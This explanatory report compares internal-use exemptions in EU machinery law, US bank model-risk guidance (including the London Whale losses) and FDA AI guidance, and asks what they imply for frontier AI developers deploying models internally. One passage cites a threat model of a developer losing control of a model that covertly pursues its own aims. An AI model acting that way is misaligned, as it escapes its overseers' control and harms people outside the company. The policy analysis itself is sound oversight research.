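# Internal-use exemptions in sector regulation and what they imply for AI developers

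## What an internal-use exemption is

An internal-use exemption is any legal arrangement that removes duties attached to a tool because only the organization that holds it uses it. Much of product law applies at the point of sale. A company that wants to sell a machine, a medicine or a diagnostic test must first show that it is safe, keep records and, for riskier products, wait for an outside body to approve it. If the company builds much the same thing for its own staff, it may not have to do any of this. Banks, drug makers, hospital laboratories, trading firms and aircraft manufacturers all depend on tools they built themselves, and their regulators have quite different views on how closely anyone outside should examine those tools.

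American bank supervisors, for example, have expected banks to control the risks of their in-house models since well before the current wave of AI. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced the supervisors' 2011 letter, SR 11-7, which is the best-known guidance on the subject.

The companies that develop the most capable AI models are now in the position these other firms have been in for decades. They use their own models for research and daily operations, often before anyone outside the company has seen them. Whether the older exemptions are a good precedent for AI developers depends on how those exemptions work and why they exist.

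### Sale, use and possession

A trigger is the event that starts a legal duty. Legislators mostly choose among three: sale or supply, use, and possession.

European machinery law has clear versions of both the supply trigger and the use trigger. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines "placing on the market" as the first supply of a product in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A manufacturer that gives machines away has still supplied them, because payment is not required. But supply ordinarily takes two parties. A factory that builds a press for its own use has supplied nobody, so the press would fall outside the regulation if supply were the only trigger.

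The regulation still covers a press that a factory builds for its own use, because it also applies to "putting into service", which means the first use of a machine in the EU for its intended purpose. The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use, so the factory has a manufacturer's duties even if it never supplies the press to anyone else. This fits the regulation's stated aim of protecting people's health and safety, including that of professional users, since a badly guarded press can crush an operator's hand whether the employer bought it or built it.

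Possession is the strictest of the three triggers. Many countries require a licence to own a firearm, even if the owner never fires or sells it. This trigger suits things that can do great harm through theft or accident before anyone uses them as intended. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines how other dangerous industries handle internal work, concentrating on biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides. It found recurring limits on who inside an organization may access these materials and what they may do with them.

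Suppose a company writes a powerful piece of software and lets no outsider use it. The software and its dangers are the same whichever trigger a regulation uses, but the company's duties differ. Under a sale trigger, it has none, however long it runs the software. Under a use trigger, they begin when the company first uses the software. Under a possession trigger, they begin as soon as the software exists, even if no one runs it.

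Lawmakers choose sale as the trigger for regulation partly because a regulator can see it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the signals that a product on the market produces whether or not its maker cooperates: user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. A tool in private use produces none of these, so a regulator whose rules are triggered by use or possession must send inspectors or trust the holder to come forward.

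A use trigger has a further weakness when the tool is software, which may not have a clear first day of use as a press does. Kwon and Casper point out that an AI model can drift from experiment into daily reliance without any moment that counts as its deployment, and that its owner can keep retraining it and connecting it to other systems afterwards. They argue that AI rules have inherited three assumptions from product law: that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from use by outsiders, and that duties start when a product enters the market.

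How far a trigger extends can also depend on a single word. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts on AI and judged that "deploy" could, in most cases, cover more than a public or commercial release. But a 2025 US federal bill defines the word as giving access outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper read this as meaning that the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment doesn't apply to a model that stays in the developer's custody.

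### Three ways for a tool to escape

Internal-use exemptions come about in three ways, and the differences affect how easily anyone can change them.

An **express carve-out** is an exception that the rule-makers wrote down. A hygiene law that covers every kitchen "except kitchens in private homes" contains one. Because the exception has a text, it also has edges. The machinery regulation excludes machines that someone has specially designed and built for research, for temporary use in laboratories. A rig that a laboratory builds for a six-week experiment fits those words. The same rig on a permanent production line does not. (The exclusion depends on purpose, place and duration rather than on who built the machine, so a research rig from an outside supplier can qualify too. It is a neighbour of the internal-use exemption rather than a pure case.)

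A **scope gap** is an unwritten exemption that arises when an activity does not meet the condition that triggers a rule. For example, a law on labels for jam sold to the public does not apply to jam that a cook makes and eats at home. A scope gap can look like deliberate leniency even when it is an accident of drafting. The people who drafted the law may have decided to leave home-made jam alone, or they may never have considered it.

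**Enforcement discretion** is a regulator's choice not to apply a rule that it says it has the power to apply. For example, a town council might believe it could fine unregistered cake stalls at the school fair, but announce that it will not. The stallholders are safe from fines as long as the council keeps to that policy. If the council changes its mind, they may argue in court that it never had the power to fine them.

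A firm that relies on an exemption has good reason to know which kind it has, because each kind ends differently. A carve-out ends when someone with the authority to amend the rule does so. Closing a scope gap takes a new trigger, or a persuasive argument that the old one was wider than people supposed. If the exemption rests on a regulator's discretion, the regulator can withdraw it, at least formally, without asking the legislature.

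The line between own use and supply is not always clear. Under long-standing European Commission guidance on product law, a product made for the maker's own use is not placed on the market. *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022), by the law firm Cooley, points out that a newer example in the same guidance, about a manufacturer supplying its own employees, appears to conflict with this. If giving a product to one's staff can count as supply, some of what looks like own use is not exempt. That would matter for a company whose thousands of employees all work with an in-house AI model.

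An exemption removes only the duties in the rule that contains it. The machinery regulation lets member states set their own requirements for protecting workers who install or use machines. A tool that is exempt from product law may still fall under workplace safety law, privacy law or negligence law.

### Who gets hurt, and by what

The case for exempting in-house tools from regulation is strongest when the firm that uses the tool is also the one that suffers if it fails. If a bakery's home-made software gets the quantities wrong, the bakery loses a batch of dough, so it has every reason to fix the software without an official telling it to. If the bakery builds its own gas oven, the family in the flat upstairs shares the danger, though they had no say in the design and may not know that the oven exists. The bakery still has some motive to be careful, but it would not suffer all the harm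 caused by its carelessness. Employees fall somewhere between the bakery and the family, because they work inside the firm but seldom decide which risks it takes.

A tool used only inside a company can still harm people outside it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the AI industry's most shocking safety events, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers that also fall largely on outsiders: a developer losing control of a model that covertly pursues its own aims, and a company gaining great power without anyone outside noticing.

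The risk of an exemption also depends on whether the danger lies in the tool or in the product it helps make. When a drug company's software proposes a molecule, patients are exposed only to the molecule, and only after regulators have examined the evidence from trials. This is an example of a later checkpoint, an outside review that a tool's output must pass before it can affect the public. If the checkpoint is good enough to catch the tool's mistakes, exempting the tool adds little risk to the public.

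That argument can fail in two ways. First, a review of the finished product may miss the kind of error the tool introduces, as when a faulty program for building aircraft software leaves a defect that ordinary testing of the software does not reveal. Second, the tool may act on the world directly, so that no one reviews its output first. For example, a program that can change a company's servers itself, rather than only suggest changes, may leave no time for anyone to reject a change.

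### Frontier models, AI agents and internal deployment

A **frontier model** is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. "General-purpose" means that the model can handle many kinds of task, unlike a program that only plays chess or ranks search results. The cutoff for "near" is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets it at one year behind the state of the art across a broad set of capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Neither definition requires the model to be on the market. Legislators more often use stand-ins that are easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training or the developer's revenue.

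An **AI agent** is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, with little step-by-step direction. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), agents can also use tools and delegate tasks to other agents. A system that finds a fault in a program, rewrites the code, tests it and installs the new version is acting as an agent, but a chatbot that drafts an email for an employee to send is not.

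**Internal deployment** is a developer's use of its own AI model inside the company, whether or not the model is ever released. Definitions vary slightly. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. Kwon and Casper use a similar definition but require the system to be doing useful work, which separates internal deployment from development. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) define "internal use" more broadly, to include models the public can already buy when the developer runs them in-house with greater capabilities, more access or weaker safety filters.

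The wider definition is better here. A developer may sell a model that refuses dangerous requests and can act only through a chat window, while its own researchers use a version that refuses nothing and can start training runs on the company's machines. The two versions share a name and work in mostly the same way, but safety tests on the commercial version are weak evidence about the risks of the internal one.

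Exemptions are relevant to AI because developers use their strongest models before the public can, and may never release some of them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced offensive hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. Some of this delay is good, since it allows time for safety testing. But developers also have a commercial motive to withhold a model that speeds up their research, because releasing it would mean selling the same tool to competitors (AI Frontiers, *The Hidden AI Frontier*). By November 2026, Mills reports, Anthropic and OpenAI both held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal deployment only. The argument for doing so is safety,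 though an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If sale is what triggers a rule's duties, keeping models internal would also mean that the fewest duties apply to the most capable ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes outside oversight of internal use as already limited.

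### Four questions for every exemption

A bank's credit model, a hospital's in-house blood test and a frontier AI model have little in common technically, but their legal treatment is easier to compare if we ask the same four questions about each.

1. **What triggers the duties?** The answer shows whether the rule covers in-house tools at all, and from what moment.
2. **What is let off, and for what reason?** A regulator may excuse a tool from advance approval and still insist on records. The reason matters as much as the extent, because an exemption that rests on a later checkpoint is a poor precedent for a tool that has none.
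3. **Who checks?** It may be the team that built the tool, independent colleagues with the standing to stop it, an outside auditor, a government inspector or nobody.
4. **What happened when the arrangement was tested?** The test may be an accident, a lawsuit, an inspection or an attempt to abolish the exemption. An exemption that has never met one may be sound, or it may only have been lucky, and without a test it is hard to tell which.

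## Banks: rules for in-house models from SR 11-7 to 2026

SR 11-7, the guidance that American bank supervisors issued in April 2011, contained no internal-use exemption because its subject was the models that banks use themselves. A bank's program for estimating how many of its mortgages will go unpaid, for example, helps it decide whom to lend to and how much money to set aside for losses. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the guidance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017.

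The supervisors had good reason to care about models that banks use only internally. A bank that relies on a bad model loses its own money first, as any other business would. But a bank is funded mostly with other people's money. If its models fail badly enough, the losses can reach the deposit insurance fund, the bank's creditors and other banks, none of which had any say in how the models worked.

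### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defined a model as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn data into numerical estimates. Every model had an input component, which supplied the data and assumptions; a processing component, which turned them into estimates; and a reporting component, which put the estimates into a form managers could use.

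A mortgage model, for example, takes the borrower's income and a forecast of house prices, uses a formula to calculate the chance of default, and gives the loan officer a report with a grade from A to E. A bank can get the inputs, the formula or the report wrong. Even with a perfect formula, it can misjudge a loan if the income figures are ten years old, or if loan officers read a C as a pass when the model's builders meant it as a warning.

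The definition of a model was broad enough to include methods that took expert judgment as an input, as long as the output was numerical. Banks' own models and those bought from vendors needed the same validation. The main trigger was use, since supervisors wanted independent staff to check a model before the bank first relied on it. Some expectations applied earlier, as developers were supposed to document and test the design while building the model.

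In banking, model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. SR 11-7 identified two sources of it. First, a model may contain errors, which can enter at any point from the theory to the computer code. Second, a bank may use a sound model for the wrong purpose, such as applying a mortgage model built on salaried borrowers to the self-employed. SR 11-7 pointed out that misuse can occur without anyone deciding to use the model differently, because markets and customers change and a model that suited them five years ago may no longer do so.

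They also asked banks to assess the combined risk of their models. If ten models all assume that house prices will not fall nationwide, a single nationwide fall could make all ten wrong, and a bank that checks them one at a time may underestimate that risk.

### Effective challenge

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was effective challenge, which means critical review of a model by competent people with the independence and standing to force changes. According to the Federal Reserve and OCC, it depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives if they did not build the model and their pay does not depend on approving it. They are competent if they understand both the mathematics and the business that relies on the model. They have influence if managers act on what they find.

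Supervisors saw a problem with relying on a model's everyday users to check it. Users know the business, and they complain when a model makes their results look worse than they think they deserve. But they seldom challenge a result that favours them, and may even take it as proof that the model is sound. For example, a loan team that earns commission on volume will dispute a model that rejects too many applicants, but it probably won't dispute one that approves too many.

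In validation, the organized form of this challenge, reviewers assessed whether the model's design made sense, monitored the model in use, and compared its estimates with what later happened. Back-testing is one version of that comparison. Suppose a model predicts that a trading desk will lose more than $10 million on only one day in 20. Over 250 trading days, losses that large should occur about 12 or 13 times. If they occur 40 times, the model is understating the risk.

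Under the 2011 text, if validation found significant deficiencies in a model, the bank was to stop using it, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them. Banks were to review every model at least once a year. They were also to track how often staff overrode a model's output, because frequent overrides suggest that the model needs rebuilding.

SR 11-7 also called for a firm-wide inventory of models, including those in development and those recently retired. Each entry would give the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it and the dates of its validation. An in-house model has no customers or reviewers who could reveal its existence, so without an inventory neither the bank's directors nor its supervisors can be sure they know which models exist.

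### Examiners inside the bank

If one of the largest banks writes an excellent validation policy and then ignores it, supervisors have some chance of noticing because they have examiners on site. The OCC's handbook for large banks, in a copy archived in 2013, describes examiners who work at these banks full-time so that the agency can assess risks continuously and talk regularly with managers and directors. The agency rotates these examiners from time to time to keep them objective.

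Federal law lets OCC examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. An examiner can therefore ask for a model's validation report, and the bank cannot refuse on the ground that the model is only for internal use. If examiners find a problem, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written notice that the bank must correct a deficiency. The agency can follow this with a formal order and fines.

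The examiners' findings are mostly confidential, which makes it easier for a bank to hand over commercially sensitive material but harder for the public to judge whether the examiners do their job well.

An AI developer could set up effective challenge voluntarily, but only legislation can give examiners a legal right of entry.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on a single portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The trouble began nine months after SR 11-7 was issued. The portfolio belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits. The office's London positions grew so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the London Whale. JPMorgan's own task force reported on the losses in January 2013, and the Senate's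 Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a much longer report that March.

The office measured its risk partly by value-at-risk (VaR). A one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95 percent level means that, according to the model, the office should lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in 20. Banks set limits on VaR, and a desk that exceeds its limit is supposed to reduce its positions or get permission to keep them.

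In January 2012 the portfolio took the office past its VaR limit of $95 million and helped push the whole bank past its own limit. On 30 January the office switched to a new VaR model, which it had been developing since the previous year. The Senate subcommittee found that the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The portfolio was no safer, but the office was now under its limit and its traders could buy more. Over the first quarter, the face value of the portfolio's net positions grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

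Part of the fall in reported risk came from an arithmetic error. The new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One step was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the result was half what it should have been. The task force concluded that the error probably halved the volatility that the model measured and so lowered the VaR.

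The one wrong cell may not explain the whole fall. The office had wanted a less conservative model, and a correct version might also have produced a lower figure.

JPMorgan had independent reviewers, but effective challenge still failed. According to the task force, the model's developer had never built a VaR model before and reported to the trader who had asked for it. Both men thought the old model overstated the risk. This is the one-sided challenge that supervisors had described a year earlier, because the users had little reason to question a new model that would restrain them less. The bank's Model Review Group noticed that the spreadsheets relied on manual work and asked the office to automate them, but approved the model before that was done. Its back-testing covered only some of the trading days in a two-month period.

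JPMorgan withdrew the model on 10 May 2012 and went back to the old one. It revised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from the $67 million it had reported in April to $129 million.

The new model was only one cause of the losses. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's various risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, and managers let the trading continue. The traders also changed how they valued their positions. Mother Jones reported in *I Can’t Keep This Going* that the subcommittee found managers had pressed them to understate losses by about $660 million over several months. A correct VaR would have removed one excuse for buying more, but it is unclear whether managers who ignored so many other warnings would have heeded this one.

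The supervisor's record also suggests that access is not enough. The OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan. The bank sent it reports that showed the breaches, and told it that a new model would greatly reduce the office's VaR. The OCC raised no objection at the time. The bank had told the examiners little about the portfolio, though, and the OCC failed to notice when some of the office's routine reports stopped arriving in early 2012. It learned the size of the trades from newspapers in April. Mother Jones reported that OCC officials told the Senate hearing they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. One of them agreed that the new way of measuring risk should have been a red flag.

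In January 2013, the OCC and the Federal Reserve ordered JPMorgan to repair its risk controls, including its management of models. That September, the bank agreed to pay about $920 million to four American and British regulators. The OCC imposed $300 million of that on the ground that the bank had engaged in unsafe or unsound practices. It could have done so even if SR 11-7 had never existed.

### What changed in April 2026

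The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7, and the OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies wanted guidance that fitted each bank's size and risks, and they cited fifteen years of experience and comments from the industry. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's examination handbook on models and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The Paypers' *OCC revises bank enforcement and supervision policies* lists the revision among several steps the OCC took to adjust the regulatory burden on banks.

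The new guidance keeps much of the old. In-house models are still its main subject, and reviewers still need expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made. But it is narrower and less strict in several places.

| | SR 11-7 (2011, withdrawn) | SR 26-2 (2026, in force) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates by means of theory and assumptions | Only complex methods; simple arithmetic and most fixed-rule software fall outside |
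| Harm that counts as model risk | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Inventory of models | An expectation for every bank | A common industry practice |
| Size of bank | Any, with lighter work for simple banks | Mostly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the guidance |

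The new definition of a model excludes simple calculations "such as those found within spreadsheets". In 2011 the supervisors had singled out home-made spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk, and a year later JPMorgan's value-at-risk model, which ran in Excel, became an example. The exclusion would not have covered that model, because it used a complex statistical method. It is more likely to cover a simple spreadsheet that no one thinks of as a model but that feeds a wrong number into something larger.

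SR 26-2 relies heavily on materiality, which combines a model's exposure and purpose and determines how much scrutiny the model deserves. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank can often measure by the size of the portfolio involved. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. Models that help meet regulatory requirements or control financial risk generally count as riskier than others. A model that forecasts Saturday visits to a branch is low on both, so the bank may need only to list it and watch for any change that would make it material. A VaR model that governs a $157 billion portfolio is high on both and calls for rigorous review.

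This is a sensible way to use a limited number of reviewers. Its weakness is that the bank itself decides which models are material. If managers wrongly judge a model immaterial, it gets only a light review, which makes the mistake hard to discover.

The $30 billion figure roughly indicates which banks the guidance is relevant to, but passing it does not trigger any legal duty. The OCC's rule on supervisory guidance treats numerical thresholds as examples only. A smaller bank may still need the guidance if it depends on many complex models or has moved beyond ordinary community banking.

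SR 26-2 also makes it easier to use a model before anyone has validated it. Banks should still normally validate first, but an urgent business need may justify using a model early. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned of them and consider controls such as a cap on the model's use. SR 11-7 also allowed early use, but when validation was not feasible, for instance because the bank had too little data. Urgency is much easier to claim than infeasibility. For example, a trading office that has just broken its risk limit, and has a new model nearly ready that shows lower risk, will sincerely believe that its need is urgent.

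The new text also praises users' insights but drops the old warning that users seldom challenge results that favour them. This omission is unfortunate because JPMorgan's experience was good evidence for the warning.

The agencies state that failure to comply with SR 26-2 will not, by itself, lead to supervisory criticism. This may be a smaller change than it sounds, because SR 11-7 was also only guidance. Since 2021, the OCC's own regulations have barred its examiners from criticizing a bank merely for departing from guidance, though they may cite guidance as an example of safe and sound conduct. SR 26-2 therefore repeats, more prominently, a limit that already applied to SR 11-7. The tone has changed, however, and compliance officers can no longer tell reluctant colleagues that supervisors expect an annual review, so they must persuade them that it is a good idea.

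### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

Footnote 3 of SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance. The Federal Reserve's brief explanation is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers older kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning program that scores loan applications.

The footnote expressly exempts tools by technology, not by place of use. A bank's generative tools are exempt whether they are used in-house or by the public, and whether the bank built them or bought them from an AI developer. The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that only five analysts ever see, but not a generative chatbot that advises a million customers.

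The boundary is likely to be awkward in practice. If an AI agent handles loan applications and uses a traditional credit model to score each one, the guidance covers the credit model but not the agent, which chooses what data to send to the model and what to do with the score. A validator could approve the credit model without ever examining the agent that makes the decisions.

The exclusion has more to recommend it than the agencies' short reason suggests. The standard tests suit models that make predictions. If a credit model predicts that 3 percent of a group of borrowers will default, the bank can count the defaults a few years later. A letter drafted by a generative model makes no prediction that the bank could check this way. A generative model may also give different answers to the same question on different days, and its vendor may update it without the bank's involvement. Banks that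 applied the standard tests to these models might produce a lot of paperwork and learn very little.

There is also some doubt about how much the footnote narrowed the guidance. SR 11-7 covered only methods with quantitative output, so a language model that summarized documents was never clearly a "model" under it. For such tools, the agencies may only have made an existing gap in coverage an explicit exemption.

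Still, novelty is a strange reason to offer less guidance. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC treated it as a reason for more caution, writing that if a bank had to use a model before validating it, other controls should make up for the uncertainty, particularly for new models. If the old tests do not fit generative AI, that is a reason to write different ones. Some of the old principles also still apply as they are. However quickly the technology changes, a bank can list its AI agents, name someone responsible for each and have independent staff try to break them.

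The agencies did not present the exclusion as final. In April the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, with particular attention to banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The agencies can end the exclusion without an act of Congress, since it exists only in their own guidance.

Banks still face constraints on their use of generative AI. Footnote 3 leaves it to each bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. Under footnote 1, supervisors can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A lender that turns down an applicant must still give specific reasons, whether a person, a scorecard or a chatbot made the decision. The largest banks must also meet the OCC's "heightened standards",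 formal guidelines adopted in 2014 that set minimum requirements for governing risk.

These protections have also been getting narrower. The OCC has proposed raising the size threshold for its heightened standards, though it expects banks that drop out to maintain robust risk management, according to Mondaq's *OCC proposes to raise threshold for applying guidelines establishing heightened standards*. The agency has also revised its enforcement policies. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* says the aim is to focus examiners on issues that materially affect a bank's soundness or legal compliance. That priority is reasonable, but the flaw in JPMorgan's spreadsheet would not have looked material to anyone until the portfolio had grown.

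### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, which partly fills the gap left by footnote 3. It gives examiners a framework for assessing how banks use what it calls "super intelligence". Following an executive order from earlier in the autumn, the OCC uses this term for everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, including a bank's customer-service chatbot, together with the technology's "promise" and "potential". The term is misleading because AI researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than any human. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

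The framework matters mainly for generative and agentic AI, since SR 26-2 already covers the rest. It binds banks even less than SR 26-2 does, because it is a resource for examiners and creates no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not even expected to use it to assess themselves. They will surely read it anyway, since knowing the likely questions helps them prepare answers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), advises clients that the framework offers insight into what examiners may consider.

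The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. Take an AI agent that pays a bank's suppliers. An examiner working through the pillars might ask the following:

1. **Purpose.** Which payments may the agent make, and from which accounts?
2. **Risk.** What happens if it pays the wrong company, and can the bank get the money back?
3. **Control.** What stops it from making a payment that it shouldn't, and does a person approve large ones?
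4. **Oversight.** Who watches the agent, and which executive answers for it?
5. **Resilience.** If the agent fails, how quickly can the bank shut it down and pay its suppliers some other way?
6. **Assurance.** What evidence is there that the controls still work?

For the control pillar, Morrison Foerster distinguishes two kinds of human involvement. A human "in the loop" reviews and approves an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" monitors the agent as it acts by itself and can step in. The second arrangement is cheaper, but it protects the bank only if the person can intervene in time. If an agent makes 500 payments a minute, a person watching a screen with a stop button may do little more than limit the number of mistakes.

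The OCC also provides illustrative risk tiers. A bank may classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has given the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The agent can move money before anyone has checked its work, whereas an employee has to read a bad draft and act on it before it does any harm.

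This example fits badly with footnote 3. SR 26-2 sets its scope by type of technology, yet seven months later one of the agencies that issued it told its examiners that type of technology is a poor guide to risk. SR 26-2 determines which systems the guidance covers, while the later document helps examiners rank the systems they find. But if AI systems should be ranked by their consequences and autonomy, it is hard to see why the same criteria shouldn't determine which systems need guidance.

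The OCC's example also counts against the idea of an internal-use exemption. The drafting model in the example is low-risk because it cannot act by itself. If the bank gave the same model access to the payment system, it would still be an internal tool, but examiners would have good reason to put it in a higher tier. Morrison Foerster lists other factors that may affect a system's classification, including whether its actions are reversible, how sensitive its data are, how wide its permissions are and which other systems depend on it. The list does not include whether the system stays inside the bank.

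## Drug companies: discovery tools are left alone, factory software is not

Drug companies rely on in-house software as heavily as banks do, but how closely regulators look at it depends on the stage of the work. A program that proposes new molecules faces almost no rules, while one that checks vials on a production line faces many, even if the same company wrote both. A proposed molecule goes through years of outside review before it reaches the public, whereas the contents of a vial may be in a patient within weeks.

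### Two exclusions in the FDA's draft guidance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines in the United States. Its draft guidance for drug companies that use AI, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers models that produce information or data to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. These decisions include the FDA's own, such as whether to approve a drug, and the steps a company takes to comply with FDA rules, such as tracking side effects once a drug is on sale. *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (Franklin, Dworkin and Cowlishaw, 2025) points out that the guidance therefore extends to records that stay in a company's files unless an FDA inspector asks for them.

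The guidance applies based on what a model is used for, so models that a company builds itself get no special treatment. It does not cover the use of AI "in drug discovery", the search for promising molecules. It also excludes AI used for "operational efficiencies", such as managing internal workflows or drafting a submission to the FDA, as long as this use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

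The exclusion for operational efficiencies has a condition, but discovery is outside the guidance however much the company relies on the model. The FDA left discovery out deliberately. In a footnote, it accepts that a drug's life cycle generally includes discovery and then defines the term without it. Both exclusions are explicit, but they are exclusions from guidance that does not bind companies even in its final form. The binding rules on trials and manufacturing apply whether or not a company uses AI.

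Almost two years later, the guidance still appears to be a draft. The FDA drug centre's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* described it as one in June 2026, as did *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) in August. The FDA had material to work with, including more than 500 submissions with AI components that its drug centre received between 2016 and 2023, and over 800 outside comments on an earlier discussion paper.

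Politics and staff turnover are more likely explanations. The draft came out in the last days of the Biden administration, and Franklin and colleagues warned that the next administration might change it. By July 2026 the FDA had lost both its commissioner and its chief AI officer, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). The acting commissioner called AI a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, the draft's listed contact at the drug centre, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who was leading AI work across the agency. The FDA (2026) has since followed the OCC in renaming AI "super intelligence".

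### The seven-step framework

For uses within its scope, the FDA's draft sets out a way to decide whether a model is credible enough for its **context of use**, the specific role it plays in answering a specific question. The FDA judges the model for that role rather than in general, so a model may be reliable enough to help choose the dose for a trial but far too unreliable to choose it alone.

One of the FDA's own examples concerns Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after taking it. The results suggested that some people were at low risk, and the company now wants an AI model to identify those who can go home. It would go through seven steps:

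1. **Define the question.** Which participants are at low enough risk to go home after their dose?
2. **Define the context of use.** The model predicts each person's risk from their baseline characteristics and laboratory results. Its prediction alone determines who stays in hospital.
3. **Assess the model risk.** Here it is high, for reasons explained below.
4. **Plan how to establish credibility.** The company describes the model and its training data, and says how it will test the model on data it has not learned from, such as records from a different trial.
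5. **Carry out the plan.**
6. **Document the results,** including any departures from the plan.
7. **Decide whether the model is adequate for this context of use.**

The FDA takes the example only as far as the third step, because the right tests depend on the details of the drug and the trial.

Model risk means almost the same here as in banking, but the FDA divides it into two parts. **Model influence** is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. **Decision consequence** is how serious a wrong decision would be, based on the severity and likelihood of the harm. The company rates each part separately, and model risk rises with either.

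For Drug A, both are high. The model alone determines which participants go home, and one it wrongly classifies as low-risk could have the reaction far from anyone who could treat it.

In the FDA's other example, the manufacturer of Drug B, an injectable medicine, wants an AI system to check from photographs that every vial contains the right amount. A wrong amount could lead to a wrong dose, so the decision consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the contents of a sample of vials from each batch by other means, which makes the model's influence low and its overall risk medium.

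A company can therefore reduce model risk by adding independent evidence, but not by arguing that the model is unlikely to be wrong. The consequence rating depends only on the decision. If Drug A's developer had a doctor examine each participant before discharge, the model's influence would fall, but the reaction would be just as dangerous.

The FDA may want very little information about a model rated low-risk, but for a high-risk one it may ask about everything from the training data to the software checks. If the evidence for a model is too weak, the company can bring in other evidence, test the model more rigorously, add safeguards or change its approach. It may also have to narrow the model's role or abandon the model.

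The FDA's arrangement has one advantage over the materiality test in SR 26-2, which lets a bank decide for itself which models deserve scrutiny. A drug company also makes the first assessment, but the FDA strongly encourages it to discuss the rating and the test plan with the agency before starting work. FDA reviewers can also reject the model's results if the company later uses them to support an application, so a company that rates its own model too leniently may have its results rejected after paying for the trial.

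### When the same model only drafts a document

Suppose the model for Drug A is a language model that reads participants' medical notes. After the trial, the company uses the same model to draft the section of its FDA submission that describes how the trial worked. An employee checks the draft against the trial plan.

The model is the same, but this second use is outside the guidance, so the company needs no credibility assessment for it. The FDA gives drafting a submission as an example of an operational efficiency, and a poorly written paragraph about the trial's design puts nobody in danger.

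The exclusion would stop applying if the company also had the model read the raw results and fill in the table of side effects, and nobody checked the figures. An error could then make the drug look safer than it is, even though the model would still be "drafting". Because such an error would affect the reliability of the study's results, the company would have to follow the seven steps.

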